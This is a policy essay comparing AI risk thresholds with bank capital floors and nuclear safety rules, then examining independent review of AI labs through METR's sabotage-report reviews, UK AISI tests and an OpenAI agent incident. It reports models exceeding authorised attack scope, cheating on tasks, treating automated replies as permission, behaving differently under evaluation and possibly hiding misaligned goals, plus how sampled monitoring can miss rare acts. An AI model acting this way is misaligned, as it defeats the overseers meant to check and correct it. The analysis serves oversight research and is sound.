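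Some officials want to make the temporary relief permanent, but *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting. Of the options compared in *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026), permanent relief would give banks the largest cut by 2033. The European Commission says in its *Questions and answers on the Report on the competitiveness of the banking sector* that it will assess the floor's impact and examine the exceptions for mortgages and unrated companies. It plans to propose legislation in early 2027.

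Competition is part of the argument, as it is among AI developers. The European Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026) supports the Basel standards but notes that other countries' delays in adopting them and deviations from them have increased concern about EU banks' ability to compete. Arnal and Lannoo reply that there is no evidence that capital requirements have held back lending in the euro area. They think much of the complaint is about banks losing a way to hold less capital.

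The United States took a different route in March 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and other regulators proposed removing most internal models for credit and operational risk. An output floor would then have little effect. Though stricter about models, the plan would also cut large banks' capital by about 4.8%, according to Schroeder's Reuters report, *Pourquoi les banques de Wall Street souhaitent que les démocrates soutiennent*. Capital's *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor* reports that the Fed's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, expects to finish the rule soon.

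### Why reactors need local analysis

Nuclear regulators also leave much of the analysis to companies, but the regulators decide how much risk is acceptable. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares three countries. American operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 a year, while in France the limit is one in 100,000. In the UK, an operator must reduce risk until any further reduction would cost disproportionately more than it was worth, and the regulator judges each plant individually.

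Plants held to the same risk limit can need different defences. A ten-metre seawall would be useless to a plant on an inland river and might be too low for one near an active ocean trench. Operators therefore carry out a site-specific hazard analysis. They list the faults, rivers or storms that could threaten the plant, estimate how often each produces an event of a given size, and work out what would reach the site. They then add the results to get the yearly chance of a flood or earthquake above any given level.

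Suppose two faults threaten a coastal plant. The first produces a great earthquake every 1,000 years on average, and a tenth of those earthquakes would send a wave of more than ten metres to the site. The second produces one every 10,000 years, and half of those would send such a wave. The combined chance of such a wave is 0.0001 + 0.00005 = 0.00015 a year, or about once in 6,700 years. An analyst who leaves out the first fault will get once in 20,000 years, and the plant will look three times as safe as it is. Measuring the second fault more precisely would not reveal the mistake.

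### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

In 2002 Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast, estimated that the highest tsunami it needed to plan for was 5.7 metres. It used a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers that relied on earthquakes in the historical record, and the record contained no great tsunami earthquake in the trench directly off Fukushima.

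In July of that year, a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published a different view. Three such earthquakes had occurred along the Japan Trench in about 400 years, and the Headquarters judged that the next could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. It put the chance within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch. Three earthquakes are not much evidence, and the Headquarters later rated its confidence in its estimates of location and probability as fairly low.

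TEPCO applied this assumption in 2008, during a safety review the regulator had ordered. It found that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the ground around four of the six reactors was ten metres above sea level. According to the government's inquiry into the accident, staff told managers that a seawall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. In July the managers decided to ask the engineering society to study the question, and to keep using the existing method until it answered.

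TEPCO reasonably asked for a review, since the figure was provisional and experts disagreed about the assumption behind it. But it left its main defences unchanged while it waited. In 2009 it raised its official estimate to only 6.1 metres. The seawater cooling pumps stood four metres above sea level, and most of the emergency generators and electrical switchgear were in basements.

The doubts about the government's assessment did not justify this. A 6% chance in 30 years is about one in 500 a year. If every such earthquake flooded the plant and damaged a reactor core, the risk would be about 20 times the American limit of one in 10,000. Even if the assessment had only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the risk would still have been about twice that limit. TEPCO could have waterproofed the rooms that held the generators, or put backup power on higher ground, without waiting for the experts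 to agree.

The society had not finished its study when a magnitude 9 earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. The tsunami reached a height of about 14 to 15 metres around the reactors. The plant lost nearly all its power, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO had told the regulator about the 15.7-metre estimate four days before the earthquake. The Japanese parliament's inquiry called the accident "manmade" and found that both TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami above ground level could cut off all power.

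Acting on the estimate might not have been enough. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable, because the earthquake was much larger than the one in the 2002 assessment and a seawall designed for that assessment would probably not have kept the water out. One judge dissented, partly because watertight buildings could have helped. The case is therefore weak evidence that a particular wall would have prevented the disaster, but much better evidence that a company can treat an unfinished review as permission to continue operating.

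### A smaller emergency zone in Tennessee

A better example comes from the US, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally requires an emergency planning zone of about ten miles around a large nuclear plant, in which authorities prepare to evacuate or shelter people. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, wanted a smaller zone for small reactors at its Clinch River site. It argued that they would hold less radioactive material than the large reactors for which the NRC had written the rule.

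In December 2019 the NRC granted an early site permit, which did not allow anyone to build a reactor, and accepted TVA's method for sizing the zone. The method set the boundary according to the dose that people outside it could receive in an accident, with the level at which American authorities consider evacuation as the threshold. Depending on the reactor, the zone could end at the site boundary or about two miles out. Because TVA had not yet chosen a reactor, the NRC required anyone who applied to build one to show that its possible releases were within the limits TVA had assumed.

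TVA needed approval before it could rely on the smaller zone, and the ten-mile rule remained the default for a design that did not qualify. The NRC accepted that the rule was too strict for this case, but it did not let TVA expose its neighbours to a higher dose.

The NRC has a separate procedure for operators that use their own risk analysis to support changes to an existing licence. The agency will not normally consider a change that raises the chance of core damage by more than one in 100,000 a year. The plant must keep its safety margins and several independent layers of protection, and the operator must monitor the effects of the change. The NRC also wants operators to track the combined effect of their changes, which guards against small increases in risk adding up to a large one. Critics of marginal-risk arguments in AI have the same concern.

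### What AI regulators could borrow

The simplest lesson from Fukushima is that a developer that thinks an external threshold is too strict should keep to it until the dispute is settled, as companies must under the AI Act when they dispute its compute presumption. Otherwise the developer gains from a slow review and has little reason to help finish it.

An AI regulator could also copy the output floor by limiting the credit a developer gets for its own measurements. In the earlier invented example, a model without safeguards caused 0.2 extra successful attacks a year, and the external limit was 0.02. Suppose the regulator let developers count at most 90% of attempts as blocked, whatever their tests showed. A developer that claimed 99% would still have to assume 0.02 attacks a year, ten times its own estimate of 0.002. It could release this model but not one twice as dangerous before safeguards.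 A careful developer with excellent filters would get less credit than its filters deserve, just as a bank with an accurate model does under the output floor.

But a floor needs a standard calculation to start from. The banking rulebook gives each type of loan a weight, whereas the Berkeley threshold for weapons depends on the word "substantially". Until outside bodies state more of their limits in numbers, a regulator can't calculate 72.5% of one.

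Prior approval helps only if the supervisor can detect a biased estimate. German supervisors approved every model and still missed the pattern, because they did not compare results across banks. An AI regulator could ask all developers to record certain predictions in the same form, such as how often attackers will get past a filter or how far a model's score will rise within six months with better tools. It could then pool the predictions and compare them with outcomes, which is called back-testing, to see whether the errors favoured release. The winner's curse is another reason to pool the data, since the developer that most underestimates the danger of a new kind of model may be the first to release one.

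Back-testing works much less well for catastrophes than for defaults, because banks have thousands of defaults to learn from each year. A reactor with ten times the risk of core damage permitted in the United States would still have about a 96% chance of running for 40 years without an accident (0.999^40). A regulator would likewise learn little from a few years without an AI-assisted biological attack about whether a developer's estimate was right.

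The banks also had more stable technology than AI developers do, and they agreed on what they were measuring. A German bank needed three years' experience with a model before using it to set capital, and an AI developer may replace its model several times in that period. Banks assessing the same company all estimate its chance of default within a year, while AI developers can measure uplift with different tasks, users and baselines. Even with these advantages and a supervisor's approval, the German banks reported an average default probability about a third below the actual rate. An AI developer without these advantages has a weaker case for a looser limit than the banks had.

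## What independent review can and cannot supply

German supervisors approved the banks' models but missed the bias in them, so an outsider's approval can be weaker evidence than it appears. AI developers increasingly invite outsiders to examine their claims about risk. A developer that wants a weaker threshold may cite such a review in place of stronger evidence of its own, but whether the review can justify that threshold depends on what the outsider did.

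### Three different jobs

People use "independent review" for three jobs. A reviewer reads the developer's report and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A tester runs the model and produces new results. An auditor compares what the developer did with what it promised in its policy. One organisation may do all three in the same project.

| Job | What the outsider needs | What comes out | Gap it can fill | What it leaves open |
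|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | The full report, the data behind it and answers from staff | A judgement on each claim | Faulty inferences and unstated assumptions | Measurements that nobody has made |
| Testing | The model, ideally without safeguards, plus computing power and time | New measurements | Abilities or behaviour that the developer's tests missed | Whatever the access and time did not cover |
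| Audit | The policy, logs, records and staff | A finding on whether the developer followed its policy | Doubt about whether promised tests and safeguards were in place | Whether the policy is strict enough |

In the earlier invented example, the developer claimed 0.01 extra successful attacks a year because its filters stopped 95% of attempts. A reviewer could notice that the 95% referred to single requests and that attackers can reword them, which raises the estimate to 0.08. A tester could attack the filters and measure how often they fail. An auditor could confirm that the filters were running for every customer. But none of these outsiders would learn how many people will try to build a weapon, unless the outsider is a government body with intelligence on those people.

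### What METR found in Anthropic's argument

METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports are the best public record of the first job. Sabotage here means a model's own actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged this risk very low but not fully negligible for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. Anthropic published the report with one internal review and one by METR.

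METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in more detail. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text on 11 February and answered more than two dozen questions. It then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version. For each main claim, METR rated the rigour of the analysis and the adequacy of the information, and said whether it agreed.

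METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". However, it found significant problems with the reasoning behind that conclusion and had two major disagreements with Anthropic.

Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from tests of its behaviour. METR was uncertain about this, because it expected the model to recognise artificial scenarios and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the results. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more.

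The other was about the limit on what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR could not tell whether the follow-up had cleared up a misunderstanding or put pressure on them.

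The difference matters a great deal in such a small survey. If the 16 were a random sample, five positive answers would mean up to about 55% of staff could have held that view, instead of 17%. Anthropic had disclosed the original answers in its system card, so METR could find the weakness by comparing the two documents, without any secret information.

METR also found that Anthropic's new report left out an assumption. Anthropic had argued that its model was unlikely to sabotage research at other AI companies, but that argument would be much weaker if another major developer used Claude at scale with poorer safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 report had listed this assumption among the conditions on which its conclusion depended.

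Some of the evidence was available only in private. Anthropic told METR that its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at sabotage, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Private answers also led METR to drop some objections. The review also improved Anthropic's argument, and METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones after Anthropic revised its report.

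But METR could not supply the missing measurements through reading alone. It recommended more rigorous tests to estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities, and thought such tests could still be built. It also recommended further training to find out how well the model could conceal bad reasoning. Nobody had done this work when the review ended.

METR agreed partly because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. METR said it would have been less confident without that record. This is reasonable evidence, since many users were in effect trying to get the most out of the model. But that evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. A developer that wants permission to exceed a limit before release cannot use a review that depends on what happened afterwards.

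METR had also tested Opus 4.6 in other work. It found 19 runs in which the model cheated on METR's software tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it used different infrastructure and different checks for the two models. These results gave METR an independent reason to doubt Anthropic's account of the model's character. A reviewer who also tests models is more useful than one who only reads reports, because the developer does not control all the evidence.

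### When an outside test contradicts the developer's

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided a clearer example of new evidence when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release. At launch, OpenAI reported that in its own test, GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond the targets it was allowed to attack, while Astra never did.

AISI's simulations produced the opposite ranking. Astra completed an unrequested attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. If AISI ran each model the same number of times, it must have run each at least 48 times to get these percentages, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap between Astra and Sol.

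Both results can be correct. Both organisations drew on the summer's incidents, but their tests used different temptations, and a model that behaves well under one may misbehave under another. Running OpenAI's test more times would not have revealed this difference.

AISI's figure has limits too. The institute switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so 29.2% is not the rate to expect from the public version. AISI thought the main limitation was that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. Unlike the two older models, Astra also often asked for permission, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A stricter reply might have produced a lower rate.

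When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local parts of the simulation were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks. AISI concluded that the model might attempt them outside a simulation as well. If the model itself may go out of bounds, OpenAI's argument for releasing it depends much more on the classifiers and monitoring.

Outside tests are no better than the developer's own at showing what a model can't do. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and expected no model released in 2026 to pass it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That implies a true success rate of at least 78% under the test's conditions, at 95% confidence. Yet AISI described the result as a minimum and thought the models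 could probably do more.

Even that minimum applies only to the simulated network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the limits AISI disclosed include disabled safeguards on the models, no human or AI team responding to the attack, and a network error that gave the models a better starting position than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. A developer could fairly raise the same points if a regulator used the result against it.

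Outside testing can also cause harm. AISI disclosed that, in 122 runs comparing two of its simulated networks, it found AI agents taking "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A company that hesitates to hand over an unprotected model may therefore have a sound reason as well as a self-interested one. If it cites the danger, it should offer a secure place to run the tests, because refusing them would leave only the company's own evidence about the model.

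A model might also behave differently depending on who is testing it. In August 2026 Transluce reported an experiment that kept the tasks the same but varied who appeared to be giving them. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI laboratories. The effects were small on average but could make a model look better to an evaluator than to an ordinary customer.

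### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

How much an outsider can learn depends on access and time. For METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, over three visits in July and August (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI set the dates of the events they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions.

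The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and how they reasoned. They did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion spread, how training had produced the behaviour or whether the planned repairs would prevent it. A regulator would most want to know these last four things before accepting a claim that the danger was under control.

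Access improved during the investigation. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set, and METR substantially revised its report. If the investigation had ended after the first two visits, it would have been just as independent but much less informative.

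METR checked for itself whether the new data was complete. The investigators randomly selected 100 of the agents' messages, tried to trace each one to a transcript, and estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any outsider given a selection of a company's records could use a similar check.

The reviewers couldn't put new questions to the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. So they could study what the agents had done, but not test whether the model would do it again, or do something worse, in other circumstances. They also couldn't retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request it, and OpenAI shared more on several occasions.

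Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even at a million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time. METR therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. The agents made mistakes that took the researchers some time to notice, and METR could not rule out that some of the agents' analysis was deliberately misleading, a problem that more documents would not have solved.

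Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. METR's experience partly supports him. Its investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had assembled the datasets. But with interviews alone, METR would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of events, and the larger dataset led to the major revision. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

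### What an audit confirms

An audit has a narrower purpose, which is to check that the safeguards a developer relies on are running as its policy requires. Anthropic's biological filters did not run on contractors' conversations for almost a year before the company noticed. A reviewer reading the safety report would have had no reason to suspect this, and a tester using the public version would have found the filters working. An auditor who compared the policy with the settings of every system in use could have found the gap much earlier.

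A developer with a weak policy can still pass an audit. One that promises to stop only when its model reaches expert level, and keeps that promise, will get the same clean report as one that stops when its model provides substantial uplift.

When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic was monitoring 10% of the use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and METR recommended raising this towards 100%. An auditor could have confirmed the 10% figure, but judging whether it is enough requires a different kind of analysis. If the company monitors one session in ten at random and the monitor detects all misbehaviour, it has a 10% chance of catching a single incident and about a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten (1 − 0.9^10). That may be enough to detect a common fault, but not to prevent one rare, serious act.

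An audit can also leave out most of what matters. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The group warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than the public. A company that has passed a narrow audit may find it easier to deflect questions about what it excluded.

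### Cotra's case for producing evidence

All three jobs depend on the developer having made a claim clear enough to check. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, argued in September 2026 that developers usually have not done this for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies make claims too general to verify or disprove, and no company has published a set that covers all the important questions. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control.

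If a company states that the risk from its model's misbehaviour is "very low", an auditor can confirm that the company followed its own procedure in reaching that conclusion, but only a disaster would clearly refute it. If the company instead predicted that its model would try to avoid monitoring in fewer than one in 10,000 internal sessions, an outsider could test that prediction on a sample of sessions.

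Cotra therefore thinks outsiders should concentrate on producing evidence. They would form their own hypotheses about the danger, test them, and publish as much of the data as possible. Readers would have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but could judge for themselves whether the conclusions followed from the data.

She gives three reasons for publication. For social and legal reasons, companies rarely share details of their safety work privately with competitors, so they learn about each other's methods mainly from public documents. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid development, could help set standards if they had the facts. And the public could tell a rigorous evaluator from one that was too friendly to the company.

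Her argument applies best to loss of control, where the theory is weakest. It applies less to claims about how often filters fail. Verifying those claims is already worthwhile, because a developer can state the failure rate as a number and an outsider can check it. The two approaches also support each other, because published evidence would help developers make claims precise enough to audit.

### The case for confidential review

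Some evidence should stay private. If a tester finds a reliable way past a biological filter, publishing the method would give it to attackers before the company could fix the filter. Publishing the test questions would also let developers train on them, which would make future scores less informative.

Protecting trade secrets is a less urgent reason for confidentiality, but it can give a reviewer access to more information. Anthropic had argued publicly that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to be reassuring. It told METR privately how the scale and training had changed between the two, and METR then thought the changes might be too large to support that argument. METR could raise this objection only because Anthropic had shared the details in confidence, and it had to reword the objection to reveal less about them.

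Governments may also have relevant classified information. Intelligence agencies could use it to check a developer's estimate of the number of likely attackers and tell the company whether the estimate was plausible, which no public process could do.

Redaction can be abused. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in the company with the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove sensitive or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact has already lost in terms of safety. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial.

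METR's reviews show how to limit the problem. METR read all five passages that Anthropic had removed from the Opus 4.6 report and said whether it accepted the reasons. It thought publishing them would have disadvantaged Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although it thought the company could have released part of one. It also said the removed material had not greatly influenced its conclusions. In the Hugging Face report, METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from what was disclosed in the text.

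Readers still have to trust METR about this, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. But in a dispute over a threshold, the most useful facts are usually the failure rate, the number of trials, the test conditions and the rule for counting success. A tester can publish all of these without revealing an attack or a training method, so confidentiality rarely justifies withholding them, though it may justify withholding the prompts.

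### Whether approval can rescue thin evidence

The approval of an expert with no stake in the release may add little, though it is the argument for letting independent review stand in for the developer's evidence. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 models are over a limit and 800 are under it. Reviewers who read a thin report on each model approve 90% of those under the limit but also 70% of those over it, because the reports contain little that would reveal the difference. Testers who run the models themselves also approve 90% of those under the limit, but only 20% of those over it.

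| | Approved, under the limit | Approved, over the limit | Chance that an approved model is over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside check | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Review of a thin report | 720 | 140 | 16% |
| Testing | 720 | 40 | 5% |

Even if the reviewers are honest and highly skilled, their approval lowers the risk only from 20% to 16%, because they depend on reports that barely distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Adding more reviewers would help little if they all read the same reports.

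Testing does better in this example because it produces the missing data. A developer with weak evidence could therefore use an outside tester's results to justify a looser threshold, if the tester had enough access and time to meet the standard the developer should have met. Anyone could then examine those results. A test that lasts three days or uses the wrong version of the model should count as limited evidence, whoever ran it.

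The same applies to reviewers who bring new information, as METR did with its own measurements of cheating. But reviewers cannot turn a survey of 16 people into a reliable upper limit on a model's abilities by agreeing with the survey's conclusion. METR did not claim to do this, and while it accepted Anthropic's overall judgement, it asked for better evidence on this point.

### When a bad result should prevail

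A single unfavourable finding can outweigh many favourable ones. If a reviewer shows that the developer's conclusion depends on a false assumption, the evidence for it was weaker than it looked, however many tests the developer ran. If a tester gets past the safeguards by a method that real attackers could use, the developer can't rebut the finding by pointing to thousands of failed attempts, because an attacker who knows that method doesn't need another.

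A reviewer who was refused information has shown much less than one who found a flaw. METR dropped several objections after Anthropic explained itself, so it would have been a mistake to overrule the company because of METR's first questions. Audit findings also need interpretation. A report filed two days late is little evidence that a model is dangerous, but a filter that was switched off during the tests may invalidate them.

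Suppose a developer has strong evidence that the chance of its model being over the limit is only 2%. The model then fails a test like the one in the example, which catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. The chance rises to about 14%, seven times what the developer claimed. The model is still probably under the limit, so the failed test does not prove the developer wrong, but the company should keep to the stricter threshold while it reproduces the test and finds out which result was misleading. If it finds an error in the tester's set-up, such as the one in AISI's simulated network, the test can be corrected and run again.

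AISI's result should override a general claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope, because the institute observed it going outside that scope. The result does not show whether the public version is safe, since OpenAI could answer that the classifiers would have blocked the attacks. OpenAI could support that answer by running the same simulations with the classifiers switched on. To show with 95% confidence that the classifiers cut the rate of completed attacks from 29.2% to below 1%, it would need about 300 runs with no completed attacks.

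## What makes a reviewer independent

A favourable report from an outside tester is informative only if the tester could have published an unfavourable one. In the earlier invented example, testers approved 20% of the models that were over the limit, so an approved model had about a 5% chance of being over it. Suppose the testers also turn a quarter of their bad findings on such models into approvals, because they want the company to invite them back. They now approve 40% of the models over the limit, and the chance that an approved model is over it doubles to about 10%, although their methods are as good as before.

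How much pressure reviewers feel depends on who chooses and pays them, who sets the questions, what access they get, who controls publication, and whether a company can drop them for an unwelcome answer. AI companies now control most of these conditions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

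### Money and the next invitation

The most obvious threat to a reviewer's independence is being paid by the company it reviews. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says that many assessors are small, which makes them more likely to depend on the companies they assess.

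METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and its work with unreleased models incentivize "a cordial relationship". It can raise money elsewhere, and secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, but only a model's developer can give it access before release.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, carried out with Redwood Research, shows how concern about future access can affect a report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting and redacting. Neither organisation needed OpenAI's money. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation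 in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood says that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". A firm that only tests unreleased models would have more to lose.

Reviewers may also have other business with the company. Anthropic chose Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator (an outside team that works inside the developer), and pays for the work. Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group to sell Anthropic's products, so an unfavourable report could cost Accenture much more than the evaluation contract. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

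Anthropic says funding should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. If every developer paid into a pool and somebody else assigned the reviewers, a reviewer could displease one company without losing its income. The pool would not remove personal ties, however. Lilian Edwards, the law professor who was wary of Anthropic's right to redact, told Krywko that putting auditors among employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Assessors who work and socialise with a company's staff may find it harder to criticise them.

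### Who may publish

Amodei said in September 2026 that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. As of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI says it asks only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators can disclose major redactions.

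A right of approval can make even an honest favourable report misleading. Suppose a company commissions five independent tests of a dangerous model and publishes only the results it likes. If each tester has a 20% chance of missing the danger, there is about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) that at least one will miss it. In the earlier example, a model with a published favourable report would then have about a 14% chance of being over the limit, compared with 20% when nobody checks. A public register of every test a company commissions would make it much harder to hide the unfavourable ones.

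OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible when the problem is a way to get past a biological filter. But if the company can release the model during the delay, people will be using it before the fault is made public.

### The EU's requirement and its exceptions

The EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed conditions for independence. Under Appendix 3.5, a company that signs must have independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The AI Office defines these evaluators as people or organisations that have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reach their conclusions free from its control. The definition doesn't specify how large a fee must be to create dependence.

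The company must give evaluators adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also provide computing power, relevant information about training data and past results, and enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission. Without that rule, it could learn the questions and train the next model on them.

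One exemption covers models that count as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The other applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code lets it decide how much. A developer that offered poor terms might attract no suitable applicants and then claim the exemption. The AI Office could guard against this by asking to see the terms.

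Even without an exemption, the developer chooses the evaluators, and their job is to measure the model. They might show that it has reached one of the developer's risk tiers after the developer concluded that it hadn't, but they have no power to reject the tier itself. Because the duty to use these evaluators comes from the Code, not the AI Act, a developer that does not sign the Code can propose another way to comply with the Act.

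### Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028. The audits will probably check only whether a developer followed its own framework, since Ziosi and colleagues trace the law to California's SB 53. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* criticises New York's law for also judging developers against their own frameworks. A bill in the New York State Senate would at least limit companies' choice of reviewers to those accredited by a state office.

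California has gone further towards judging the models themselves. In June 2026, the sponsors of SB 813 and AB 1405 said they were amending the bills to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). Governor Newsom signed both in September, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria.

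Fathom, the non-profit that promotes this model, wants the verifiers to use their own tools and methods to establish that a system poses no threat of catastrophic harm. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* contrasts this with an audit of a company's paperwork. A verifier that tests the system itself could find it too dangerous even if the developer had followed its own policy perfectly. Of the arrangements described here, this one is most likely to produce a judgement on the threshold.

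Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that an earlier version of SB 813 would have offered companies some legal immunity in return for voluntary certification. If companies can choose among several verifiers and a certificate protects them in court, the most lenient verifier may win the most customers. Fathom's own chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, verifiers might start "rubber-stamping" to keep AI companies' business. The state would therefore have to test the verifiers' judgement, perhaps by giving several of them the same model, and withdraw the licences of those that miss obvious dangers.

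CDT warns that a poorly built system might miss the most serious ways AI causes harm. A certificate for a public chatbot, for instance, might cover its answers but not the theft of its weights or the company's internal use of the model.

### Voluntary promises

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The one-page document is voluntary and has no rules on how to carry out the reviews. A company could satisfy it with a narrow check of its own procedures.

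Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty sounds broader. The evaluators will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values, with access comparable to an employee's. But when Anthropic announced the arrangement, it was still working out what the evaluators would be allowed to see and how they would report their findings. METR has also continued to examine Anthropic outside this arrangement. In November, it published an assessment of how AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, which is relevant to the company's threshold for automated research.

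Altman promised "employee-like access" too. The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November provide less, although they include useful protections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out many of the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
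- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. It will set its own priorities within that run, but the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

Apollo can state which questions it could not assess and how any redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. These terms let readers see where evidence is missing, which makes the report more useful than one that gives only conclusions.

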